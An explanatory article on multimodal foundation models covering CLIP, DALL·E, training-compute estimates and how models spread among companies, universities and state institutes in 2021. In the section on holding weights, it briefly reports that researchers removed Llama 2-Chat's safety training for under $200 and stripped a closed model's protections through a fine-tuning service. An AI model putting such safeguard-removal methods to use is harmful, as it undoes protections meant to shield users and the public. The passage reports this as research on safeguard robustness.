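# Multimodal pre-trained models and the spread of capable foundation models among companies, universities and state institutes

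## What a multimodal pre-trained model is and what it means to hold one

A multimodal pre-trained model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on very large amounts of more than one kind of data, most often images and text, before anyone adapts it to a particular job. The American company OpenAI presented two such models in January 2021. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, and DALL·E produces pictures from written descriptions. Within about two years, companies, universities, state-backed institutes and volunteer groups in several countries had built comparable systems, and some had put theirs online for anyone to download. Governments and outside researchers have since tried to establish which organisations hold capable models, and their answers depend heavily on how they define "holding" a model.

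The word "diffusion" has two unrelated senses in this literature. Policy researchers use it for the spread of models from one organisation to others. Engineers use it for a technique, most familiar from image generators, that turns noise into a picture or other data step by step. A "diffusion model" is a model built on this technique, and the image model Stable Diffusion is named after it. "Spread" is the safer word for the movement of models between organisations.

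### Pre-training, weights and fine-tuning

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer compares the model's output with the correct answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers. GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

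Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the sentence "I like ___ sprouts", in which the model has to guess the missing word. The text supplies the answer, so nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can train on as much as they can collect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for today's leading models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

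Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, which produces a derivative model. A hospital group, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a large set of X-rays. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training. An organisation that obtains someone else's weights therefore avoids nearly all of the computing expense and can still adapt the model to its own purposes. Often it doesn't need to fine-tune at all, since GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few worked examples in the user's prompt, with no change to its weights.

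Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples include CLIP, GPT-3 and BERT, a text model that Google built into its search engine. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for many others, which also inherit its defects. Researchers still use the definition, though loosely. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) notes that they have since applied it to many kinds of model, and proposes a narrower class of models that handle new tasks immediately, without fine-tuning.

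A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. For example, a person can photograph a foreign menu and ask a chatbot what the dishes are. The foundation model GPT-3 processed only text, whereas GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, also processes images and audio.

### Training compute as a measure of a model

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model, so they often describe it by its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For a dense text model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input, a short formula gives a good estimate:

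C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting operations. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

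OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 operations because they use a more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many. Their figure leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the words of a passage to one another, because attention usually accounted for less than a tenth of the total in the models they compared.

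The formula needs care with other designs. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, counts only the active parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, so using the full count would overstate the computation by a factor of about 23. Some models that combine images and text, such as CLIP, process the two separately, so they have no single stream of tokens to count. For these models, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for scaling research, measures the operations in one forward pass and multiplies them by the number of training samples. As described, that method leaves out the backward pass, so its totals are not directly comparable with those from the formula.

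Compute became a stand-in for capability because the two have risen together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the fitted curve implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Brown and colleagues extended the range of compute by another factor of 100 and found little deviation from the curve. Compute is also easier to compare than test results, which research groups report on different tests and in different languages. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can work out its training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that the operators of computing facilities may be able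 to verify it.

Compute is still a flawed measure, and it is getting worse because better methods and data keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, but the evidence is thin and the range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay's example of gpt-oss-20b, a small 2025 model that does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge with the same training compute, is easier to rely on than the overall rate. A newer model can even beat its predecessor with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI managed this by putting more effort into the training that follows pre-training. The same article points out that training compute is also hard to define, since it is unclear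 whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. Many current models solve harder problems when they can compute for longer before answering, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of capability should count this computation too. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the thresholds in some laws count only training. Comparing training compute across types of data can also easily mislead, because different modalities, in the California report's words, "use vastly different amounts of training compute". For example, an image-text model trained with a hundredth of GPT-3's compute may be among the best of its kind.

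### Four positions an organisation can be in

News reports often say that a company or a country "has" a model. That may describe any of four quite different situations.

| Position | What the organisation can do | Can the original developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| It trained the model | Run, study and alter the model, decide who else gets it, and reuse the data, code and experience for a successor | The question does not arise: it is the developer |
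| It has a copy of the weights | Run the model in private, study it, fine-tune it and pass on copies | Not in practice. A licence can forbid some uses, but the file stays where it is |
| It has API access | Send inputs to the owner's servers and receive outputs; fine-tune only if the owner offers that service | Yes, by closing the account |
| It only sells a product built on someone else's model | Design the interface, the instructions and the filters around the model | Yes, by cutting off the supply; the seller must then find another model |

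Organisations in the top two rows are holders because they possess the weights. An application programming interface (API) is the channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights also controls the model's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only changes the weights, and the holder can change them again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It also cites researchers who removed the protections from a closed model through the owner's own fine-tuning service, so restricting users to an API does not always prevent tampering. The owner can shut down such a service, but no one can recall published weights.

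A company that downloads a model's weights may still lack the training data, code and people it would need to build the next model. It also needs hardware and some skill to run the one it has, though less than one might expect. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, estimated that generating 150 million English words with BLOOM, a downloadable model about the size of GPT-3, would take about $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Running BLOOM would also require a highly able computer science graduate and three months of effort.

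A product on the market is weak evidence that its seller holds a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. They give the example of a company that designs its own customer service chatbot and runs it on another company's AI. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI sold access to Stable Diffusion through a website called DreamStudio and also offered the model for download. A person using the website did not hold the weights, but could have become a holder by downloading them.

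Developers can choose how much access to give to a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The last two are easy to confuse because many people call any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the public can download, "open source". Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the source code, training data and documentation. Anyone who has the weights holds the model, but these other materials matter a good deal for building another.

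### Routes by which models spread

Cottier studied how other organisations acquired models like GPT-3 and found that the cost of compute slowed them most. The study sorts the ways of acquiring a model into four categories, which apply equally well to models that handle images.

Open publication is the simplest way for a model to spread. The developer makes the model available to the public or agrees to let someone else do so. The number of holders can then jump from one to thousands in a day, and no one has to keep a list of them.

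In replication, a second team trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one. Cottier counts a replication as successful if the new model scores within two percentage points of the original on the same tests, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate replication of GPT-3, only just met it. Replication costs far more than downloading a model, and it shows that the second team can train a large model.

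Incremental research is the more common case, in which a team makes a fairly small change to a published method and produces a comparable or better model. Strictly speaking, the team does not acquire the original model, but Cottier includes this case because a team that can do this could probably have replicated the original.

Multiple discovery means that two groups reach the same idea or result independently. It is hard to establish because both groups have usually read the same earlier papers. It affects whether secrecy works, since withholding a paper does little to delay a rival who was about to find the same thing.

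Cottier set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered up to then, but that changed within months. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a text model, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week the weights were on the message board 4chan, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Such a leak has the same effect as open publication, but without the developer's consent. A thief, however, has good reason to keep quiet, so theft may add a holder whom outsiders cannot count.

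Distillation, which the study did not examine as a separate route, means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the compute to train. An estimate based on compute alone would badly underrate such a model. DistilBERT's developers had BERT's weights, but a customer with only API access can also collect a model's answers and train on them. The new model will keep working even if the owner closes that customer's account.

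## CLIP and DALL·E, January 2021

### Image-and-text models before 2021

Universities and companies were already training models on images and text together when OpenAI presented CLIP and DALL·E. ViLBERT (2019) came from researchers at Georgia Tech, Facebook and Oregon State University, LXMERT (2019) from the University of North Carolina, and UNITER (2019) from Microsoft. All three used an object detector, trained on hand-labelled pictures, to pick out the regions of a photograph that seemed to contain an object. A transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT-3, then processed these regions together with the words of the caption. During pre-training the developers hid some of the words and regions, and the model learned to predict them. They then fine-tuned the model separately for each task, such as answering questions about a photograph.

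These models were small enough for a university group to build. ViLBERT's developers used about three million captioned images from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset, and eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. UNITER's developers used fewer than ten million image-caption pairs.

Only a few laboratories worked at a much larger scale. In 2018 Facebook trained image classifiers on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using the hashtags as labels. Google had JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million labelled images. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had each trained text models with more than ten billion parameters. When OpenAI announced its new image model, CLIP, it said the hardware and time it had used were similar to those of existing large image models. The four examples it cited all came from Facebook or Google.

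The idea behind CLIP also came from earlier work. OpenAI credits a group at Facebook that in 2016 trained a model on the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photographs, then had it sort pictures into categories without training on labelled examples of them. The model got 11.5% right on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2020 three more projects, VirTex, ICMLM and ConVIRT, returned to learning from captions with newer kinds of network. ConVIRT, which dealt with medical images, had the same training objective as CLIP. But these projects trained for days on 100,000 to 200,000 images, whereas Facebook and Google had put years of processor time into their largest image classifiers. OpenAI's researchers considered this difference in scale crucial and set out to close the gap with CLIP.

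### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a computer can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The measure used is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption score high and mismatched pairs score low.

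In each training step, CLIP encodes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. The result is an N × N matrix with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

The computer then divides each similarity by a small number τ, the temperature, which CLIP learns along with its weights and which controls how much small differences count:

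s(i, j) = cos(image i, caption j) / τ

Two penalties follow from these scores. The first treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as answers, and the second treats each caption as a question with the N images as answers:

Image penalty = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

Caption penalty = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(j, i) ]

Loss = (image penalty + caption penalty) / 2

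The fraction in the square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, called cross-entropy, and the loss is symmetric because it averages this penalty over the two directions.

Suppose, for example, that a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1, so each score is ten times the cosine similarity. Partway through training, the similarities might be as follows.

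| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the cake | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The scores in the dog's row are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, so the model gives the right caption a probability of 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.844. The penalty is −ln 0.844 = 0.17. The same steps give the bicycle photo a probability of 0.665 and a penalty of 0.41. For the cake photo, the model wrongly gives the bicycle caption the highest probability. The right caption has a probability of only 0.245, and the penalty is 1.41. The image penalty is the average of the three, 0.66.

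Down the columns, the model matches the dog caption to its photo with probability 0.705, the bicycle caption with 0.665 and the cake caption with 0.422. The penalties are 0.35, 0.41 and 0.86, which average 0.54. The loss is therefore (0.66 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.60. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, and a perfect model's loss would approach 0.

Most of the change to the weights here comes from the cake photo. If its similarity to its own caption rose to 0.3, and its similarity to the bicycle caption fell to 0.1, the loss would drop to 0.25. In a real batch the task is much harder, because the right caption is one among 32,768. A batch that size will contain many photos of dogs, so some of the captions treated as mismatches will be good descriptions. The method counts them as wrong anyway and relies on the number of examples to average out the error.

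OpenAI first tried training a model to write an image's caption word by word, as VirTex did, but this was hard to scale up. According to OpenAI, the matching task was 4 to 10 times as efficient in small and medium-sized experiments, measured by accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a text model processes words, brought a further threefold gain over a ResNet, the older standard design for image models. If the two gains multiply, CLIP needed between a twelfth and a thirtieth of the compute that the first approach would have taken, which probably made the project affordable.

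### From a list of words to a classifier

Before CLIP, a developer who wanted a program to tell cats from dogs collected labelled photographs of both and trained a model on them. Labelling could take a lot of work. OpenAI notes that ImageNet's full collection of 14 million images took more than 25,000 workers to label. CLIP needs only the names of the categories. A user writes a short sentence for each one, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and the answer is the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. None of this changes the model's weights, so the user can add a third category by writing another sentence. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task.

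OpenAI's page for *CLIP* on GitHub, a website for sharing software, has an example in which the model compares a picture of a diagram with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". CLIP gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The finished model multiplies the cosine similarity between the picture and each label by 100 before turning the results into probabilities, which amounts to a temperature of 0.01. Since ln(0.993 / 0.0042) is about 5.5, "a diagram" beat "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the multiplier. They also add up to 100% whatever labels the user types, so if the only choices were "a dog" and "a cat", CLIP would give one of them a high probability even for a picture of a teapot, provided that label fit slightly better.

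The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly in this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, but the best specialised models of early 2021 were above 88%. The large rise from Facebook's 11.5% cannot be credited to a single idea, because CLIP also had more than ten times as many images and a much better type of network. OpenAI gained almost five percentage points over bare category names by adding the phrase "a photo of a" and then averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentence templates for each category.

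A model trained on ImageNet often does much worse on sketches or unusual photographs of the same objects than on ImageNet's own images. OpenAI reports that CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75%. The researchers suspected that ordinary models learn the quirks of the benchmark they are tested on. To check this, they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but its average accuracy across seven other datasets did not improve. This supports their suspicion and is good evidence that zero-shot scores are a fairer guide than most to how a model will do in practice.

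CLIP did little better than chance at counting objects or estimating how far away the nearest car was, and it did poorly at distinguishing models of car or species of flower. It could read printed words in pictures, but it recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a classic test on which people score 99.75%. It could not write captions or draw images, although its scores for how well a text matches an image proved useful in building other models.

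### CLIP's data and hardware

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using the text in place of labels. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* reported the 400 million figure on the day of the announcement. To gather the pairs, the researchers drew up a list of 500,000 search terms and collected pairs whose text contained one of them, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate.

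The researchers trained eight models of different sizes, five ResNets and three vision transformers, and each went through the whole dataset 32 times. The largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia, which is about 8 years of work for a single GPU. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 of them, or about 29 years for a single GPU. The vision transformer was the better model despite needing less computation. After one more pass through the data with higher-resolution images, it became the model that reached 76.2%.

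### How DALL·E draws

DALL·E generates images much as GPT-3 generates text, by repeatedly predicting the next token in a sequence. In DALL·E, the sequence begins with a caption and continues with an image. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021) describes the method in full. OpenAI published it in February, a month after announcing DALL·E.

Using individual pixels would make the sequence far too long. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and much of that is fine detail that contributes little to recognising what the picture shows. So Ramesh and colleagues first trained a separate network, a discrete variational autoencoder, to compress images. Its encoder converts an image into a grid of 32 × 32 tokens, and its decoder converts the grid back into an image. Each token represents roughly a patch of 8 × 8 pixels and has one of 8,192 possible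 values. This makes the sequence 192 times shorter. Some detail is lost, including the texture of fur and the lettering on shop signs, but the image remains recognisable.

The second network is the transformer, with 12 billion parameters. Its input is up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens, a sequence of at most 1,280. In training it learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so that the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

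p(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₂₈₀) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₁₂₈₀ | x₁, …, x₁₂₇₉)

Predicting the image tokens counts for seven-eighths of the loss and predicting the text for one-eighth, since the researchers mainly wanted to generate images. The user supplies a caption, and the transformer computes a probability for each of the 8,192 possible values of the first image token. The computer picks a value at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process for each following token until the grid is full. The decoder turns the grid into pixels. Because the model works from the top left to the bottom right, it can also complete a picture when given the upper part. Ramesh and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cat and the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom", and it sometimes drew the sketch, although nobody had trained it for this.

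CLIP also contributed to DALL·E's published results by ranking the 512 candidate images generated for each caption by how well they fitted it. In its 5 January announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI showed the top 32 for each caption and said that none were selected by hand, except for the thumbnails and standalone images. A single run of the model would have produced a worse image. Most of the benefit from ranking came early, with the paper's measurements showing diminishing returns beyond 32 candidates.

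The transformer's training data consisted of 250 million image-text pairs. They included Conceptual Captions, pairs from Wikipedia and part of YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr material. The researchers removed pairs with very short or non-English captions, stock phrases such as "photographed on" with a date, and images more than twice as long in one direction as in the other. Training took 1,024 V100 GPUs and 430,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each. The model therefore saw about 440 million pairs, fewer than two passes through the data. Multiplying by 1,280 tokens gives 5.6 × 10^11 tokens, and the formula for dense models gives a rough total:

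6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (5.6 × 10^11) ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about an eighth of the compute for GPT-3. It leaves out the compression network, which the researchers trained on 64 GPUs.

To test DALL·E, Ramesh and colleagues used captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and compared its pictures with those of DF-GAN, a leading earlier model trained on that set. Five people judged each pair, and the majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic in 90% of cases and a better match to the caption in 93%. The second figure may be inflated because CLIP had already picked the best-matching picture out of 512. DALL·E's training data also contained about a fifth of the MS-COCO test images, though without their captions, but removing those images did not significantly change the automatic scores.

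DALL·E did much worse on a specialised set of bird photographs than earlier models trained on birds. It also made mistakes with complicated captions. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters. OpenAI also reported that DALL·E succeeded much less often as captions named more objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning could make the model fail altogether.

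### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI published the CLIP paper when it announced the model, but the DALL·E paper was still to come, as the newsletter article *Tell Me a Picture* noted at the time. OpenAI also put some of CLIP's weights online immediately and released the others over the next 15 months, roughly from smallest to largest.

| Date | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The CLIP paper, code for running the model, and the weights of two smaller versions, RN50 and ViT-B/32 |
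| February 2021 | The DALL·E paper, and the code and weights of its image compressor |
| By July 2021 | Four more CLIP models: RN101, RN50x4, RN50x16 and ViT-B/16 |
| January 2022 | The largest ResNet, RN50x64, and the large vision transformer, ViT-L/14 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px, the best CLIP model |

In these names, "RN" stands for ResNet and "ViT" for vision transformer. ViT-B/32, the better of the two models in the first release, scores 63.2% on ImageNet, according to notes from the outside project OpenCLIP, copied on Ecosyste.ms. Because of the delay, outsiders went more than a year without access to a model OpenAI already had that scored 13 percentage points higher.

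A programmer can get the weights by typing one line of code with the model's name. The software downloads the file if it is not already on the computer, and nobody has to approve the download. OpenAI later also offered ViT-L/14 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

CLIP's conditions of use were loose. In its *Model Card*, OpenAI describes the model as a research project that it did not develop for general deployment, and advises researchers to study its abilities carefully in each setting before deploying it. This advice is not binding, and the software carries the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. It is less clear whether the licence covers the model's weights. An outside group that redistributes the best model's weights, in *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, lists their licence as unknown because OpenAI published no separate statement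 for them. The group offers to take the file down if a rights holder objects.

OpenAI never published CLIP's 400 million training pairs or its training code. It also withheld DALL·E's 250 million training pairs and the 12-billion-parameter transformer that generates images from captions. It did publish DALL·E's image compressor, which converts pictures to tokens and back but cannot interpret captions. OpenAI did not give outsiders API access to the first DALL·E. Visitors to the announcement page could change words in ready-made captions and view images that OpenAI had generated in advance. OpenAI wrote there that it planned to study the model's effects on certain professions, its potential for bias and longer-term ethical questions, but it did not give these as reasons for withholding the model.

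### What others could learn from the papers

A capable team could still learn nearly all the necessary steps from the two papers. For CLIP, it knew the design of both encoders, the loss, the batch size, how much data to collect and how to search for it, and how many GPUs and days training took. The central procedure was so simple that OpenAI's researchers printed it as short pseudocode. A team that wanted its own CLIP had to collect the images, write the training software and pay for the hardware.

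OpenCLIP is a direct test of how complete the recipe was. OpenAI had identified a subset of about 15 million images from YFCC100M on which it trained a smaller CLIP for comparison, so outsiders could train on the same pictures. According to the copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, OpenCLIP's model scored 32.7% on ImageNet and OpenAI's scored 31.3%, so the recipe lacked nothing essential. OpenAI's own RN50, a network of the same type, reached about 60% with the full 400 million pairs, which shows how much the private data improved performance.

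DALL·E was harder to copy, but Ramesh and colleagues published their solutions to the engineering problems of training it. They write that the biggest difficulty was training the model with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones, once it had more than a billion parameters. Some of the corrections that training passes back through the network became so small that the 16-bit format rounded them to zero, and learning broke down. They fixed this by multiplying the corrections in each block of the network by a separate scaling factor that rose or fell automatically during training. The model took up 24 gigabytes, too much for one 16-gigabyte GPU, so they split it across the eight GPUs in each machine. They also compressed the traffic between machines by about 85%. The appendices give the settings for these methods. A team that followed them could have skipped many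 failed attempts, but would still have needed hundreds of GPUs to train a model of that size in a reasonable time.

Before January 2021, a laboratory considering weeks of training on captions from the web with a large computer did not know whether the result would be any good. The papers also settled this question, which engineering details alone could not have done, and showed roughly what results to expect and how much computing they would require. This helped rivals even where OpenAI kept the weights, and it is probably the main reason withholding DALL·E's transformer did not delay them for long.

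Hobbyists soon combined CLIP's published weights with existing image generators. The generator made a picture, CLIP scored it against a caption, and the software repeatedly adjusted the picture to raise the score. This gave people a crude substitute for DALL·E within weeks of its announcement. The weights could also help with the missing data, because CLIP can filter billions of pictures from the web, discarding those whose text does not fit. The volunteer group LAION built its public datasets this way. Beaumont reported in *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (2022) that by September 2022 a CLIP model trained on one of these datasets had reached 78.0% on ImageNet, slightly above OpenAI's best.

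## Companies, universities and state institutes build their own, 2021

In the year after OpenAI presented CLIP and DALL·E, organisations in the United States, China, South Korea and Russia announced large image-text models of their own. The table lists the best-known ones in order of appearance. It also includes HyperCLOVA, which handled only text, because its announcement was part of the same trend. BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute sponsored by China's science ministry and the city of Beijing. An asterisk marks an entry that still needs checking against the developer's own documents.

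| Model | 2021 | Organisations | Type | Country | Training data | Parameters | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Feb. | Google | Company | US | 1.8 billion image-text pairs | About 800 million | Paper |
| M6 | March | Alibaba, Tsinghua University | Company, university | China | 60.5 million images, 292 GB of text | 10 billion; 100 billion as a mixture of experts | Paper |
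| BriVL (WenLan project) | March | Renmin University, Chinese Academy of Sciences | University, state academy | China | 30 million pairs | 1 billion | Paper, two web applications |
| HyperCLOVA | May | Naver | Company | South Korea | 562 billion tokens of text | 204 billion announced, 82 billion documented | Paper, plans for API access |
| CogView | May | Tsinghua University, Alibaba, BAAI | University, company, state institute | China | 30 million pairs | 4 billion | Paper, code, weights |
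| Wu Dao 2.0 | June | BAAI and partner universities | State institute, universities | China | 4.9 TB of images and text | 1.75 trillion as a mixture of experts | Some component models |
| BriVL, second version | Oct. | Renmin University and partners | Universities | China | 650 million pairs | 5.3 billion | Paper |
| ruDALL-E* | Nov. | Sber | State-controlled bank | Russia | About 120 million pairs | 1.3 billion and 12 billion | Weights of the smaller version |
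| Florence* | Nov. | Microsoft | Company | US | 900 million pairs | About 900 million | Paper |
| EXAONE* | Dec. | LG | Company | South Korea | 250 million pairs, plus text | 300 billion | Announcement |
| ERNIE-ViLG | Dec. | Baidu | Company | China | 145 million pairs* | 10 billion | Paper |

### February: Google's ALIGN

OpenAI had put some care into CLIP's dataset, starting from a list of 500,000 search terms. At Google, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) did much less curation for *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They collected pictures from the web along with their alt text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image. They removed pornography, very small or narrow pictures, descriptions shared by more than ten images, and descriptions of fewer than three or more than twenty words. Most of the noise stayed in,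 including captions such as "file london barge race 2 jpg". Their dataset had 1.8 billion pairs, more than four times as many as OpenAI's.

ALIGN has the same basic design as CLIP and about 800 million parameters, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Google trained it on 1,024 of its own TPU cores for 1.2 million steps of 16,384 pairs each, or nearly 20 billion pairs, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP.

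ALIGN classified 76.4% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without training on any of them, about the same as CLIP's 76.2%. Given a caption and 1,000 Flickr photographs, ALIGN's first choice was the matching photograph 75.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for CLIP. Jia and colleagues concluded that enough data can make up for its noise. Other organisations with a large crawl of the web could therefore skip much of the work of selecting image-caption pairs.

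Google published the method but not the weights. It had probably begun the project before OpenAI's announcement, since a month is very little time to gather 1.8 billion pairs and train on them. If so, the project is a fair example of multiple discovery, and OpenAI could not have prevented it by keeping CLIP secret.

### March: M6, from Alibaba and Tsinghua

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and Tsinghua University in Beijing presented M6 in early March. In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) observed that most work of this kind used English, and that Chinese lacked both large datasets and large models. They gathered 60.5 million images (1.9 terabytes) and 292 gigabytes of text. About 46 million of the images came from ordinary web pages, 8 million from online shops and 6.5 million from encyclopedias. Only a third of the text came with pictures. For pictures from ordinary web pages,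 the researchers used the surrounding text as the caption, whether or not it described the picture.

The M6 team cut each picture into patches and used a ResNet to turn each patch into a list of numbers. M6 receives these lists as a sequence, together with the words. UNITER and similar models used an object detector, but when the M6 team ran one on a million product photographs, it found fewer than five objects in over 90% of them, so detection would have added little.

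Many language systems have two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. In M6 a single transformer with one set of weights does both jobs. A mask, which is a rule about which positions may draw on which others, makes the difference. Image patches and input text can use information from both directions, as in an encoder. In the text that the model has to produce, each word can use only what came earlier, as in a decoder. With this arrangement the researchers could train one network on four exercises:

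- restoring missing stretches of a text
- continuing a text
- describing a picture
- restoring missing stretches of a text with a picture as a clue

After pre-training, M6 could identify the Great Wall in a photograph and add a few sentences about its significance. Lin and colleagues write that it could not directly answer questions about details such as colour or number. To generate pictures, they used the two-stage method Ramesh and colleagues had described for DALL·E and fine-tuned M6 on 1.8 million product photographs from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It then drew items that did not exist, such as high-heeled shoes in military camouflage.

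The team built M6 in three sizes.

| | M6-base | M6-10B | M6-100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 50 | 24 |
| Width (numbers representing each token) | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Experts | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Total parameters | 327 million | 10 billion | 100 billion |

M6-10B, a dense model, was too large for one GPU, so the team split the calculations within each layer among several GPUs. They followed Megatron-LM, a method that Nvidia had published along with its code, and so did not have to invent a way of training a model of this size. Clark mentioned Nvidia's code in the headline of *Import AI 239*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, but Lin and colleagues say only that they followed the Megatron-LM implementation, so it is unclear how much of the code they reused.

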